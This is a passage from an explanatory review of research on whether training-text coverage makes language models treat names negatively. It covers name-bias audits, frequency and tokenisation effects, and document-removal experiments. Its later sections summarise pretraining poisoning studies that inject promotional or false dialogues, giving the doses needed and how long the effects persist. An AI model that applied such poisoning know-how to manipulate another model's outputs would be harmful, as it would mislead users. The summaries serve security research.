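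The team then had two models rate applicants from 1 to 10. When the models were given only the fourth sentence of the summary, the scores for the eight versions of a single application differed by at least two points in 14% of cases with one model and 21% with the other. With the whole summary, the figures were 6% and 8%. No group scored consistently lower on the fourth sentence alone, but there were small, consistent differences between groups when the models rated the original résumés with names attached. Changing the name could therefore change an individual applicant's score even when each group's average stayed the same.

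### When the text says little about the person

In *Large Language Models Reproduce Racial Stereotypes When Used for Text Annotation*, Törnberg (2026) gave 19 models texts with almost no relevant information, such as "Hi, I'm [NAME]. I enjoy quiet moments at home. Routine suits me fine." He asked yes-or-no questions about the person, such as whether they were lazy, intelligent or worth hiring. The experiment used 200 names from five groups and 39 questions, and produced about four million answers.

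These texts don't show whether the person is lazy or intelligent, but the prompt required an answer, so a model that used the name as a clue was doing roughly what it had been asked to do. The test is therefore good at detecting associations but a poor guide to how a model behaves when it has better evidence.

Even so, the effects were small. For each model and question, Törnberg compared names from each of four minority groups with White names, and 116 of the 2,964 comparisons were statistically significant. Eighteen of the 19 models were more likely to call people with Black names aggressive, but the average gap was 1.2 percentage points and only one model's result was significant. This agreement is also weaker evidence than 18 independent results would be, because eight of the models came from OpenAI and all 19 were tested on the same names and texts. The largest penalty was for self-discipline,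 where people with Black names got "yes" answers 6 percentage points less often.

In hiring, by contrast, all 19 models favored people with Arab names over people with White names, by an average of 7.6 points, and 12 of the results were significant. Törnberg thinks that developers may have overcorrected for a well-known form of discrimination. He did not test the models before later training, but a second experiment is consistent with this explanation. When he rewrote introductions in African American Vernacular English, the same models became about 30 points less likely to judge the writer worth hiring. Developers who check for discrimination by name may have overlooked dialect.

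The results for Arab names fit poorly with a simple explanation based on news about crime and terrorism. Eighteen of the 19 models were less likely to call people with these names angry, and the average gaps for aggression and having been in prison were only 0.2 points. Either such news did not lead the models to associate these names with much negativity, or later training suppressed the association.

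*Name-Bias in Large Language Models* made models choose between two names, without the option to answer "either". The experiment collected 300,000 answers from five small models, using 30 sentences and names that were popular in the United States in the 1980s or the 2010s. Moving a man's name from first to second place multiplied the odds that a model would choose the name listed first by 1.3 to 2.2. Race had a much weaker effect, and its direction differed between models, favouring White names in three of the five.

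Some of those choices were sensible, since "Just celebrated a 45th birthday" fits a name from the 1980s better than one from the 2010s. But the models also linked women's names more strongly than usual to a sentence about fighting with a spouse, though a name doesn't indicate whether someone does that. The researchers call their task contrived and say it mainly tests associations, not harm.

These results suggest that an ordinary name matters more when a model has little other information. This would also fit the 2019 finding that names changed toxicity scores more in comments that contained few other signs of abuse. The comparison is rough because the studies used different models and measured different things, and a gap of 0.09 on a ten-point scale can't be converted into odds of choosing a name. The résumé study gives mixed support, since longer résumés led to fewer large changes in seven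 of eight tests, but résumés that listed more jobs led to more of them.

Politicians' names affected the answers even when the sentence was supposed to determine them. A model's training text contains a great deal about Donald Trump, whereas "Tamika" identifies nobody in particular. The news sentences were also difficult. Even the larger Llama model had an F1 score of only 0.73 in English with the original names, so it was often wrong, and a name can easily change the answer when the decision is close.

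### What else a name signals

If a model treats "Tamika" worse than "Emily", the cause might be negative text about people called Tamika. But a first name also suggests when and where someone was born and their family's religion and wealth, and the model could be responding to any of these.

The names in Törnberg's lists suggest more than race or ethnicity. The Black women's names include Bessie, Hattie and Mable, which suggest someone born several generations before a woman named Shaniqua. The Asian names, such as Xiu, Takeshi and Minji, suggest people born in China, Japan or Korea more than Asian Americans, many of whom have names like Kevin or Grace. A lower rating for confidence could therefore reflect assumptions about immigrants or about speaking a second language. Fatima and Ibrahim suggest Islam as well as Arab origin, and the "Arab" list also contains Arlene, Alain and Rajesh. Törnberg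 selected names partly by how close their vectors were to phrases such as "Arab person", so the lists depend on another model's associations.

The names Omar Al-Hassan and John Smith suggest different religions and nationalities as well as different ethnic origins. Using many names for each group reduces the effect of any one name's quirks, but it doesn't help when most of the names in a group also suggest another trait, such as the same religion.

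The résumé study is direct evidence that the group a name suggests affects a model's output. In seven of eight tests, pairs of names from different racial groups produced large changes more often than pairs from the same group, while differences in name length had no effect. The results for invented politicians also support this. Nobody had written news stories about most of them, but the models still gave slightly lower scores to those with Russian-sounding names.

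Negative contexts could still be a cause despite this objection. A model may have learned from negative training text to associate Russians with war, or poor neighbourhoods with crime, and then applied the association to any name that suggests the group. If so, removing every story about a particular name would do little to help the people who have it, because the model learned the association from text about the group.

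A better test would compare names that suggest the same gender, generation, class and origin but have received very different press coverage. None of these studies of ordinary names did this. They grouped names by the traits the names suggest and did not measure what anyone had written about people with those names.

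## Comparing model output with the training text

To test whether negative coverage makes a model score a name as negative, researchers need to measure how negative the training text about each name is and check whether that predicts the model's score. They also have to rule out the rival explanation that the model scores a name as negative only because the name is rare in the training text. The right fix depends on the cause, because adding more bad news about a name should worsen its score if negative coverage is to blame, but might improve it if rarity is.

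### Why a rare name can look negative

Some names are far more common than others. *Unmasking the Mask* (2021) gives counts for Wikipedia and a large collection of books, the kind of text that BERT learned from. "James" occurs 491,860 times and "Jamal" 6,292 times. Many of the "James" occurrences will be surnames or the names of kings and places, but a model still has about 78 times as many examples of "James".

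In word vectors, rarity alone can make a name look negative. *Negative Associations in Word Embeddings Predict anti-Black Bias Across Regions* (van Loon, Giorgi and colleagues, 2022) gives two reasons. People use negative words less often, on average, than positive ones, and training tends to group words of similar frequency, whatever they mean. A rare name therefore tends to end up closer to negative words.

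Suppose, as an invented example, that all vectors have length 1 and that one number in each vector tracks frequency. This number is 0.3 for a common name, −0.3 for a rare name, 0.2 for pleasant words and −0.2 for unpleasant words. The rest of each name's vector adds nothing to its cosine with either set of words. The cosine between the common name and a pleasant word is then 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.06, and with an unpleasant word it is −0.06. WEAT subtracts the second from the first, so the common name's association is 0.12 and the rare name's is −0.12. Comparing a group of such common names with a group of such rare names would give an effect size of 2, the largest possible, even if the training text contained nothing bad about anyone.

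Frequency can also create a false link between coverage and a model's output. Suppose common names tend to have better coverage (a correlation of 0.5) and also get better scores (0.4). Coverage and scores would then have a correlation of 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.20 even if coverage had no effect of its own. Frequency can likewise appear to matter when only coverage does, so a convincing study has to measure both.

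### Black names in American tweets

van Loon and colleagues found a case in which frequency seems to explain most of an apparent bias. They collected 1.12 billion tweets, posted between 2010 and 2014, from 214 metropolitan areas in the United States. They trained a word2vec model on a sample from every area, then trained a separate copy of it further on 500,000 tweets from each area. Finally, they ran WEAT on each copy, using names and words from the study by Caliskan and colleagues. A higher score meant that Black names were less closely associated with pleasant words than White names were.

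Areas with higher scores also had more implicit bias on the psychological test that inspired WEAT, in a version with Black and White faces, as would be expected if the scores measured prejudice. The correlation was 0.23, and it was still 0.22 after the team controlled for poverty, education, population and other features of each area. But when they controlled instead for how often local tweets used Black names relative to White ones, it fell to 0.06 and was no longer statistically significant.

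The table shows how strongly the WEAT scores were associated with this and four other measures.

| Measure | No controls | Controlling for share of Black residents | Controlling for relative frequency of Black names |
|---|---|---|---|
| Implicit bias | 0.23 | 0.12 | 0.06 |
| Explicit bias | 0.23 | 0.16 | 0.10 |
| Racial resentment | −0.19 | −0.09 | −0.05 |
| Opposition to affirmative action | −0.23 | −0.12 | −0.08 |
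| Residential segregation | −0.19 | −0.12 | −0.12 |

Three of the five associations would have the opposite sign if WEAT measured prejudice. For example, areas with more racial resentment had lower anti-Black scores. This makes more sense if the scores mostly reflect how often people mention Black names, which depends largely on how many Black people live in the area.

van Loon and colleagues conclude that the bias they detected was entirely an artefact of the method. Their data don't quite show that. The figure for segregation fell only from −0.19 to −0.12, and a result can stop being significant without being zero. They also didn't measure the tone of the tweets. In areas with few Black residents, people might mention Black names mostly when discussing crime in the national news. Rarity and negative contexts would then go together, and controlling for one would hide some of the effect of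 the other.

The study undermines WEAT scores as evidence of how people write about a group if that group's names are also rarer. African American names are probably less common on the web, which may account for part of the gap that Caliskan and colleagues found. Their result is therefore weak evidence that web pages portray people with those names negatively.

The vectors are still biased, whatever the reason. A sentiment classifier that relies on them could give rare names lower scores. The study also does not show that frequency produced the 2017 result, because it compared regions instead of individual names and used word2vec instead of GloVe.

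### Names in one piece and names in several

Newer models treat rare names differently from the start because of tokenisation, which divides text into tokens. GPT-2's method, byte-pair encoding, builds a vocabulary of tokens from single characters by repeatedly merging the two neighbouring pieces that most often occur together in a large text collection. After enough merges, a common name is usually a single token, while a rare one is still in pieces that the model has to combine. How a name is divided depends on the method and the text collection. An and Rudinger (2023), in *Nichelle and Nancy*, note that "Nancy" is one token in BERT but two, "N" and "ancy", in GPT-2.

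Wolfe and Caliskan (2021), in *Low Frequency Names Exhibit Bias and Overfitting in Contextualizing Language Models*, counted 3,757 first names in reconstructions of the training text of four models. White men's names were the most common in every collection. BERT had a single token for 61.9% of White men's names but only 8.1% of Black women's. Across the four models, the rank correlation between a name's frequency and whether it was a single token ranged from 0.63 to 0.84. (A rank correlation compares the order of two lists, and is 1 if the orders are identical.)

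The two researchers then put each name into the sentence "This person's name is ..." and compared the name's vector with those of pleasant and unpleasant words. The table gives the rank correlation between frequency and pleasantness for names that are not predominantly White. A positive correlation means that rarer names tended to score as less pleasant.

| Words used | BERT | GPT-2 | T5 | XLNet |
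|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long lists (25 words) | 0.492 | −0.011 | 0.020 | −0.139 |
| Short lists (8 words) | −0.021 | −0.022 | 0.229 | 0.020 |

The paper emphasises the result of 0.492, but only one of the other seven is clearly positive. Even in BERT, the effect disappears with the shorter lists. So the problem that van Loon and colleagues found in word2vec doesn't reliably occur in models that recalculate a word's vector for each sentence.

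Wolfe and Caliskan found a more consistent pattern when they put every name into the same 1,000 sentences from Reddit. In all four models, the vectors of rare names changed less from one sentence to another than those of common names. If a few stories about bad events had given a rare name negative associations, a harmless new sentence might therefore do less to offset them.

They attributed this pattern to overfitting, meaning that the models had learned the few contexts of each rare name too closely. Part of their evidence was that the vectors of rare names moved further from their starting values as the model processed them. But *Erratum to 2021.emnlp-main.41* (Wolfe, 2022) reported an error in the code for this measurement, and the corrected measurement had no significant correlation with name frequency. The vectors of rare names still vary less, but the case for overfitting is weaker.

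### Does the number of tokens matter by itself?

An and Rudinger tried to separate the effect of tokenisation from the effects of race and gender. They gave a fine-tuned BERT model multiple-choice questions about everyday situations involving a named person. For each of 686 names, they recorded how often the model chose wrong answers containing particular words. For example, when the person was called Nichelle, the model chose wrong answers containing "violent" about 3% of the time.

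They then used these records to guess which of two groups a name came from. For most pairs of groups, the guesses were almost always right. If the model had treated the groups alike, they would have been right about half the time. This was true of groups that differed only in race and of groups that differed only in the number of tokens. The results were weaker in RoBERTa and GPT-2.

However, names with more tokens also tend to be rarer, and the groups were not matched on frequency, so the apparent effect of tokenisation may be partly an effect of frequency. Like the Wasserstein distance, the measure has no positive or negative direction.

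In their September 2026 study, Nayeem and Rafiei matched names more closely. They formed 200 pairs in which one name was a single token in three models and the other was two or three tokens. The two names in a pair suggested the same gender and ethnic group, and were similar in length and in how many Florida voters had them. They used half the pairs to design the test and the other half for the main results.

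The test measured which adjectives a model's internal state favoured partway through its calculations. Each adjective had a weight between −5 and 5. For a fellowship application, "excellent" counted as 5, "promising" as 0.94 and "lacking" as −3.13. On average, single-token names scored 0.131 higher than their partners for fellowships, 0.072 higher for hiring and 0.051 higher for loans. These differences are small on this scale and came mostly from one model, Qwen, whose gaps were between 0.154 and 0.366. Llama's gaps were at most 0.026. In the third model, Ministral, single-token names scored lower than their partners for loans.

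In a fourth task, where the models assessed a patient, single-token names scored 0.059 higher on medical concern, which the researchers measured with words such as "worried" and "ill". This suggests that single-token names moved the models toward whatever quality the task was about, good or bad, and were not simply more positive. By the final layer, the gaps for hiring and medical concern had reversed, so results from earlier layers don't reliably show what a model would write.

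Names matched on the number of voters who have them can still differ in how often they appear in training text. If two names are equally common among voters but one also belongs to a celebrity, that name will appear far more often on the web, in different contexts, and is more likely to be a single token. Nayeem and Rafiei acknowledge that they could not observe how often the names appeared in training, and they don't claim that tokenisation alone causes the differences.

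### Surprising names in the same tweet

Researchers who lack the training text can ask how surprising a name is to the model, using perplexity. For a model that predicts the next word, the perplexity of a text of n words is

perplexity = e^(−(log p₁ + log p₂ + ... + log pₙ)/n)

where p₁ is the probability the model gave to the first word, and so on. If the model gives every word a probability of 1/20, the perplexity is 20, as if it were choosing among 20 equally likely words each time.

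Barriere and Cifuentes (2024), in *A Study of Nationality Bias in Names and Perplexity*, used models that fill in hidden words instead of predicting the next one, so they needed a slightly different measure. They hid each token in turn and calculated

log-perplexity = −(sum over all tokens of log P(token | the rest of the text))

A single-token name with a probability of 1/100 at its position adds 4.6 to this sum, and one with a probability of 1/10,000 adds 9.2. A name split into three tokens adds three terms, so the measure can reflect tokenisation as well as familiarity.

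The researchers used software to find people's names in 8,891 English tweets. They replaced these with common names from various countries, making 50 versions of each tweet per country. For each tweet, they calculated how log-perplexity correlated with a sentiment classifier's output across the versions, then averaged the results. The versions of a tweet differ only in the names, so differences between tweets can't produce the correlation.

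Overall, log-perplexity had a correlation of 0.11 with the probability of "negative" and −0.14 with the probability of "positive". The model therefore scored the same tweet as slightly more positive when the name was more familiar. The effect is small, accounting for only 1–2% of the variation. It also appears among names from the same country, with a correlation with "positive" of −0.18 for British names and −0.08 for Moroccan ones, so the pattern isn't only a preference for certain nationalities.

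Sentiment classifiers may rate unfamiliar text as negative whether or not it contains names. Barriere and Cifuentes translated the tweets into Basque and Maori, which they considered unknown to the model. Translated tweets with higher perplexity tended to be rated more negative, with correlations of 0.25 and 0.35. In English the correlation was −0.11, so tweets with higher perplexity were, if anything, rated slightly less negative.

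But unfamiliarity can't explain all their results. When they inserted Moroccan names, an emotion classifier labelled 60% more tweets as angry. Hungarian and Polish names are presumably also unusual in English tweets, but inserting them slightly reduced the number labelled as angry. Negative associations with Moroccan or Arabic names are a plausible reason for the difference, although the researchers didn't examine the training text for them.

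A hate-speech classifier showed nearly the opposite pattern. British names increased the number of tweets it flagged by 23.5%, and Moroccan names by only 2%, so a familiar name isn't an advantage in every system. The sentiment and hate-speech classifiers were fine-tuned on different labelled data, which may explain the difference.

Inserting names from any of the 15 countries in the main results made the sentiment classifier label more tweets negative. The increase was 5.4% for British names, 7.9% for Indian names and 3.4% for Polish names. Barriere and Cifuentes think this happened because random names don't fit the tweets as well as the originals did. If a tweet about a football match names a player, for example, almost any replacement will be out of place. So, as in the 2019 test, it is safer to compare the inserted names with one another than with the originals.

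Perplexity has the same problem, since a name can raise a tweet's perplexity either because it is rare in general or because it doesn't belong in that tweet. Counting names in the training text avoids this ambiguity.

### Counting names in published training text

A few developers have published the text they trained their models on. In *Pretraining Exposure Explains Popularity Judgments in Large Language Models*, Mozafari, Piryani and Jatowt (2026) searched all 7.4 trillion tokens used to train two OLMo models. They counted how often 2,000 people, places, organisations, artworks and products appeared, including under other names. They then asked the models which of two people or things was more popular, and combined the answers into a ranking.

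For the larger model, the rank correlation between these rankings and the counts in the training text averaged 0.795, and was 0.837 for people. The counts agreed better with the model's rankings than with the number of visits to Wikipedia pages. So the model's output contains a good deal of information about how often it has processed a name.

The high correlation depends partly on which names the team chose. From 5,000 candidates of each type, they kept only the 200 most common and the 200 rarest, which are easy to tell apart. For people, the correlation was 0.137 among the rare names and 0.602 among the common ones. More importantly, the study measured popularity, not sentiment. We would expect frequency to predict a judgement of popularity, but a popular name can have a terrible reputation.

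Merullo, Smith and colleagues (2025), in *On Linear Representations and Pretraining Data Frequency in Language Models*, compared the frequency of a name with the frequency of what appears alongside it. They studied 25 kinds of fact, such as which instrument a musician plays. For each kind, they looked for one simple calculation that turns the model's vector for a subject, such as Miles Davis, into its vector for the answer, the trumpet. They tested each calculation by using it to edit a subject's vector and checking whether the model's answer changed, for example to the guitar.

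The calculation worked best for the kinds of fact whose subjects and answers often appeared together in the training text. How well it worked had a correlation of 0.82 with how often they appeared together, compared with 0.66 for the frequency of the subjects and 0.59 for the frequency of the answers. In the 7-billion-parameter OLMo model, the calculation worked consistently once the average pair had appeared together about 1,000 times. The threshold was about 2,000 for GPT-J and about 4,000 for a smaller OLMo model.

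For this kind of learning, the words that appeared near a name mattered more than how often the name occurred. That favours the explanation based on contexts, but only by analogy. The link between a musician and an instrument is a specific fact, while negativity may come from thousands of different words, and Merullo and colleagues deliberately left out associations that are not factual. Their thresholds describe when one simple calculation works across a whole category of facts, so they do not mean that a person must appear in 1,000 bad stories before a model associates the name with them.

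### Measuring the tone of training text

Measuring tone takes more work than counting names because each passage has to be judged. In *Bias Dynamics in BabyLMs*, Trhlik, Caines and Buttery (2026) used a sentiment classifier on two collections of training text. One contained 100 million words, chosen to resemble what a child hears and reads, and the other was a reconstruction of BERT's training text. For sentences that mentioned a particular religion, ethnic group or LGBTQ+ topic, they subtracted the percentage of negative sentences from the percentage of positive ones.

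The smaller collection was more negative about most topics, but not about Muslims. The differences between topics were otherwise broadly similar in the two collections, with LGBTQ+ topics the main exception. However, the researchers scored topics rather than people's names, and they used the scores to check that the two collections were comparable, not to predict how a model would treat each topic. In their other experiments, they altered the smaller collection and retrained models on it.

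*Building Trust in Clinical LLMs* (2025) compares the sentiment of what several models wrote about ethnic groups and genders with the sentiment of Wikipedia texts about the same groups. The differences from Wikipedia depended on both the model and its training dataset. Models trained on the paper's own dataset wrote more neutrally about ethnic groups, and their sentiment about men and women did not shift from Wikipedia's. This is some evidence that the choice of training text affects tone, but again for groups rather than names. The study also used Wikipedia as a fixed baseline instead of scoring the passages that each model learned from.

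In *Is Wikipedia Politically Biased?*, another Manhattan Institute report, Rozado (2024) comes closest to making the comparison needed to test the claim about names. He took 1,628 political terms, most of them names of politicians, journalists and organisations, and found the Wikipedia paragraphs that mentioned them. He then used GPT-3.5 Turbo to label the sentiment toward each term in up to 200 paragraphs. The average was 106 labels per term, including 24 other terms used as a check. The labels tended to be more negative for right-of-centre American politicians than for left-of-centre ones, but the difference was negligible for British members of parliament.

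The labels measure sentiment toward the named target, not just the tone of the paragraph. But GPT-3.5 Turbo could see the names, so its own associations with them may have affected the labels, as in Rozado's later study. Hiding the names would have reduced this risk.

Rozado then looked for the same pattern in OpenAI's technology. He trained word2vec on Wikipedia and measured how close each political term was to positive and negative words, then repeated the measurement with an OpenAI model that converts text into vectors. The two sets of results had a mild to moderate correlation. He didn't compare the paragraph labels with what a chatbot wrote.

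He argues that Wikipedia probably influenced OpenAI's models, because Wikipedia came first and OpenAI has acknowledged training earlier models on it. He also accepts that some other factor may have influenced both. Newspapers are an obvious candidate, since Wikipedia's editors rely on them and OpenAI's training text probably includes them too.

Name frequency could also explain the correlation. A little-known politician's name is probably rare in both Wikipedia and OpenAI's training text. If rarity moves a name closer to negative words in both sets of vectors, the two sets will agree even if the tone of Wikipedia has no effect. Rozado describes no control for frequency, so his correlation has the same weakness that van Loon and colleagues found in WEAT.

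### A test that could separate tone from frequency

No published study appears to have scored the tone of the training passages about each name and compared those scores with a model's output while controlling for how often the name occurs. Researchers could now do this with the collection described in *LMEnt* (Gottesman, Gilaie-Dotan and colleagues, 2025). It contains English Wikipedia, labeled to show where the text mentions each of more than seven million people, places and other things. It also includes 12 language models trained on that text and about 4,000 copies of those models saved during training.

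The labels cover mentions that a search for a name would miss. If an article reads "Marsh denied the charge. A jury convicted him in May," a search for sentences containing "Marsh" would find the denial but not the conviction. The labels also distinguish people or things with the same name, such as the city of Buffalo and its American football team. When Gottesman and colleagues retrieved many passages about a subject, more than 97% of those found through the labels were relevant, compared with as few as 27% of those found through text searches.

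A researcher could collect every passage in the training text about each of several thousand people. With the names hidden, human readers or a model would then score the passages for how many negative events they describe and for how they present the person. The two measures could differ widely for someone like Fannie Lou Hamer, an American civil rights activist. Police jailed her and had her beaten, but she scored +0.12 in the 2025 test by Elbouanani and colleagues, close to Falcone and Kennedy. If the way passages present a person predicts the tested model's output and the number of negative events doesn't, the simplest version of the claim about negative contexts is wrong.

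The researcher would next put each name into the same set of harmless sentences, record the model's average score, and fit an equation such as

score = a + b × tone + c × log(number of mentions) + d × number of tokens

The number b measures how much the score changes with tone among names that are equally common and have the same number of tokens. If b is close to zero and c is large, frequency is the better explanation. If b is large, tone predicts the output even after accounting for frequency. The equation could also include gender, nationality and profession, since those may affect both a person's coverage and the model's output.

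Adding a term for tone multiplied by the logarithm of the number of mentions would show whether negative coverage lowers a name's score more when the name is mentioned often. The derivation for GloVe did not resolve this question.

The saved copies allow a more direct test, because a researcher can find out when the model first processed the passages about a person. If those passages are mostly negative, the researcher can compare the name's score in the copies saved just before and just after the model processed some of them. The name's tokens, gender and nationality are the same in both copies, so they can't explain a change. For the negative passages to be the cause, the score would have to fall by more than the scores of similar people whose passages in the same period were neutral. If rarity were the only problem, both negative and neutral passages should improve the score.

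Gottesman and colleagues used the collection to study how the models learn facts, and found that the models learn a fact better when the text names its subject explicitly. Similarly, "A jury convicted Marsh" might affect the name's score more than "A jury convicted him" does. A researcher could check this by using the labels to count the two kinds of mention separately.

Such a study might not show how a chatbot trained on thousands of times as much text treats names. The largest of the 12 models has one billion parameters. On one standard test, it answered only 7.4% of factual questions correctly, although it answered 66% correctly when the subject and answer often appear together. Wikipedia also contains much less abuse and gossip than the news sites and comment sections that motivated the claim, so a weak effect there would not rule out a stronger one elsewhere.

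## Changing the training text and the training stage

Names that get different press coverage usually differ in other ways, such as how common they are, how a model splits them into tokens and what kind of person they suggest. Statistical controls account only for the differences that researchers have measured. Researchers can avoid this problem by changing only the training text about a name and retraining the model. The name keeps its spelling, tokens and gender, so none of these can explain a change in its score.

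The derivation for GloVe shows what to expect. In that example, name A occurred near "fraud" 80 times and near "award" 20 times, name B had the reverse, and the difference between them was 2.77. Suppose that researchers delete half of A's occurrences near "fraud" and retrain. Under an exact fit, the difference becomes

log(40/20) − log(20/80) ≈ 0.69 + 1.39 = 2.08

If the difference came from the length or spelling of A instead, deleting those stories would not reduce it.

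Retraining is expensive, and because it involves chance, two models trained on identical text come out slightly different. Researchers therefore need to train several models for each version of the text.

### Removing articles from Wikipedia and the *New York Times*

Brunet and colleagues wanted to know how much each document in a collection contributes to an association in GloVe vectors. They defined the contribution as

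contribution = B(w) − B(w̃)

where B is the WEAT effect size, w is the set of vectors trained on all the text, and w̃ is the set trained on everything except that document. If the effect size is 1.14 with an article and 1.13 without it, the article's contribution is 0.01.

Calculating this directly would mean retraining once for every document, and their *New York Times* collection had 1.4 million. So they estimated the new vectors instead. GloVe adjusts each vector until small changes no longer reduce its error, which means that the slope of the error is zero. Removing an article changes some of the counts, and the slope at the old vector is then no longer zero. The estimate moves the vector to roughly where the slope would be zero again:

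w̃_i ≈ w_i − H_i⁻¹(g̃_i − g_i)

- w_i is the original vector of word i, and w̃_i is the estimated new one.
- g_i and g̃_i are the slopes of the word's error at the original vector, before and after the removal.
- H_i measures how quickly the slope changes as the vector moves.

If the vector were a single number, a change in slope of 0.2 and an H of 4 would lower it by 0.2/4 = 0.05. The method treats everything else in the GloVe equation as fixed, so the team could handle each word separately and only had to handle the few words in the test.

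They then checked the estimates by removing sets of documents and retraining five times on the remaining documents. In every comparison, the estimates accounted for at least 98.5% of the variation in the real changes, though the estimates were too small when an association reversed.

One of their tests measured how much more closely men were associated with science words than with arts words. The table shows how this association changed in Simple English Wikipedia, a collection of 29,344 articles, after the team removed the articles that contributed most to it. A fall of more than 100% means the association reversed. For the last column, the team chose articles with a simpler method, based only on how often words occur together.

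| Articles removed | Chosen by the estimate | Chosen by simple counts |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | −40% | −4% |
| 30 | −57% | −23% |
| 100 | −147% | −50% |
| 300 | −187% | −67% |

Removing 1,000 articles from the *New York Times* collection, or 0.07% of it, reversed the association in GloVe. Removing the 10,000 articles that contributed most to the association in GloVe also reduced the effect size in word2vec, from 1.35 to 0.11.

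Removing 10,000 random articles made no significant difference in any of six attempts. Removing the sets of articles that the team chose for their influence made a significant difference for 38 of the 40 sets across both collections. The effect therefore came from the content of the articles rather than the loss of text. For word vectors, this is strong evidence that the contexts in the training text cause the associations.

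Most of the influential articles had effects that make sense. Obituaries of male astronomers strengthened the link between men and science, and an article called "For Women in Astronomy, a Glass Ceiling in the Sky" weakened it. But some of the most influential articles contained none of the science or arts words in the test, only related words. This supports the earlier suggestion that deleting every sentence that contains both a name and "fraud" might not remove the association.

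The removals shifted rare words the most. The logarithm of a word's frequency accounted for 83% of the variation in how far its position shifted relative to the other test words. So a handful of stories could change the associations of an uncommon name, but it would take many more to change those of a famous one.

The team did not test whether names scored as pleasant or unpleasant. Their other test compared musical instruments with weapons, using the same lists of pleasant and unpleasant words as the names test by Caliskan and colleagues. The only names of people in either test were "einstein" and "shakespeare", which the gender test used as a science word and an arts word.

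Even so, one of the articles that weakened the link between men and science was headed "Einstein Letters Tell of Anguished Love Affair". It plausibly did so by putting his name near words such as "she" and "her". If so, an incidental event in someone's life affected the vector for his name, which is a small example of what the claim describes. The same method, applied to two people's names instead of the instruments and weapons, would list the articles that did most to make one name score as less pleasant than the other.

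### Adding praise for one company

Security researchers have done the opposite experiment, adding text to a language model's training data to see how someone could influence the model by tampering with that data. Zhang, Rando and colleagues (2024), in *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs*, pretrained models with 604 million to 7 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens of text. In one experiment, 0.1% of the tokens were short dialogues that always favoured the same side of each comparison. Fifty comparisons were between products, such as HP and Epson printers. Another fifty were factual, and the dialogues gave the wrong answer, for example that Mont Blanc is taller than Everest.

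Using questions that had not appeared in training, the team tested whether a model gave a higher probability to "HP makes more ink-efficient printers than Epson" than to the same sentence with the names swapped. Even after chatbot fine-tuning, the models favoured the promoted product or the false claim more often than models trained without the added text. One 7-billion-parameter model produced a reply to a user stating that Texas is smaller than California and giving false areas for both.

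Some of the false claims were about people, such as the claim that Napoleon was born before Julius Caesar. So added text can change what a model writes about someone, though a wrong date of birth is not a negative association. The effect had no clear relationship with model size. The team notes that it used only about 5% of the text in a full training run, so its models only approximate finished ones.

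In *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (2026), Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues varied the amount of added text and the size of the model. They used three pairs of rivals: Citroën and Renault, Boeing and Airbus, and Pfizer and Moderna. For each pair, they wrote 60 questions with answers that favoured the first company for reasons such as reliability, safety or cost. They put 40 of these into the pretraining text of a new model and kept the other 20 for testing. In the test, they compared the probability the model gave each answer with the probability it gave the same answer with the names swapped.

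The table gives the percentage of cases in which the model favoured the promoted company, for different shares of added text. A model with no preference would score 50%. The last column shows how much higher the model with the most added text scored than a clean model of the same size, after the team fine-tuned both.

| Parameters | No added text | 0.001% of tokens | 0.01% of tokens | 0.1% of tokens | Gap at 0.1% after fine-tuning |
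|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 65 million | 55.3% | 58.3% | 64.8% | 73.9% | 7.4 points |
| 150 million | 53.2% | 57.9% | 69.2% | 73.3% | 5.6 points |
| 260 million | 53.3% | 59.8% | 68.4% | 73.0% | 4.9 points |
| 709 million | 52.1% | 63.2% | 69.8% | 72.9% | 0.9 points |
| 1.3 billion | 52.5% | 63.7% | 71.2% | 71.5% | 2.6 points |

At 1.3 billion parameters, preference for the promoted company rose from 52.5% to 71.5% with the most added text. A tenth as much text produced almost the same increase, and a hundredth as much produced more than half of it, so the effect grows quickly at first and then levels off.

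At the lowest dose, the score rose by 11.2 points in the largest model and 3.0 in the smallest. The team trained each model on about 40 tokens per parameter, so the same percentage meant 20 times as much added text for the largest model as for the smallest. The difference in scores therefore doesn't necessarily mean that larger models are easier to influence.

Comparing models that received similar amounts of added text is more informative. The 65-million-parameter model at 0.01% and the 709-million-parameter model at 0.001% both received a little under 300,000 added tokens, and their scores rose by 9.5 and 11.1 points. With ten times as much added text, their scores rose by 18.6 and 17.6 points. The effect seems to depend mainly on the amount of added text, not on its share of the total or the size of the model.

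In the derivation for GloVe, by contrast, only proportions mattered. The larger models must also have processed more ordinary text about the companies, yet this did not dilute the effect, probably because ordinary text rarely compares Citroën with Renault for driving on rough roads and so did little to offset the added statements. Ordinary coverage of a person would probably matter more, because every story about someone affects the general tone of the text around the name.

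Fine-tuning removed most of the effect, especially in the larger models. The gap fell from 18.6 to 7.4 points in the smallest model and from 19.0 to 2.6 in the largest. The test had only 60 questions across the three pairs of companies, so a gap of 2.6 points corresponds to fewer than two questions and could be due to chance.

Those figures are for added text laid out as a conversation between a user and an assistant. The team also tried plain text without the user and assistant labels, which is closer to how people write about companies on the web. Before fine-tuning, the plain text had almost the same effect on the largest model, a rise of 18.2 points. After fine-tuning, that model scored 0.3 points below the clean one.

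Part of the loss may come from testing the fine-tuned models in a chat format that did not appear in the added text. But the smallest model was tested in the same way and kept about half of the effect of the plain text. Zhang and colleagues reported a consistent effect after fine-tuning in models of up to 7 billion parameters. The two teams used different fine-tuning data and comparisons, so it isn't clear which difference accounts for the stronger result.

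The associations with real politicians seem harder to remove. In the 2026 audit by Elbouanani and colleagues, models trained to follow instructions still had about four fifths as much bias, on average, as base models. That makes sense if the politicians' associations come from many different texts rather than from 40 statements repeated in training.

### From praise of companies to bad news about people

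These experiments show that changing a small part of the pretraining text can change how a language model responds to a name. But the added text openly stated that one company was better than another. The claim about names is that a model scores unrelated sentences about a person as negative merely because that person appeared in bad news, perhaps as a victim or a reporter.

In "Citroën is a better option than Renault", the two names are about equally close to "better". Learning only from nearby words would therefore do little to make a model favour Citroën, except that the added text tended to repeat the promoted company's name more often. To learn the preference fully, a model has to use word order. The results are therefore better evidence that models learn the claims made about a name than that they absorb negativity from nearby words.

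The test questions also had much the same form as the training text. A model could do well by learning that "than Renault" is a more likely phrase than "than Citroën", and it might still give "I drove a Renault to the market" the same sentiment score as before. Because the tests were all comparisons, they can't show whether Renault's name had become negative in general.

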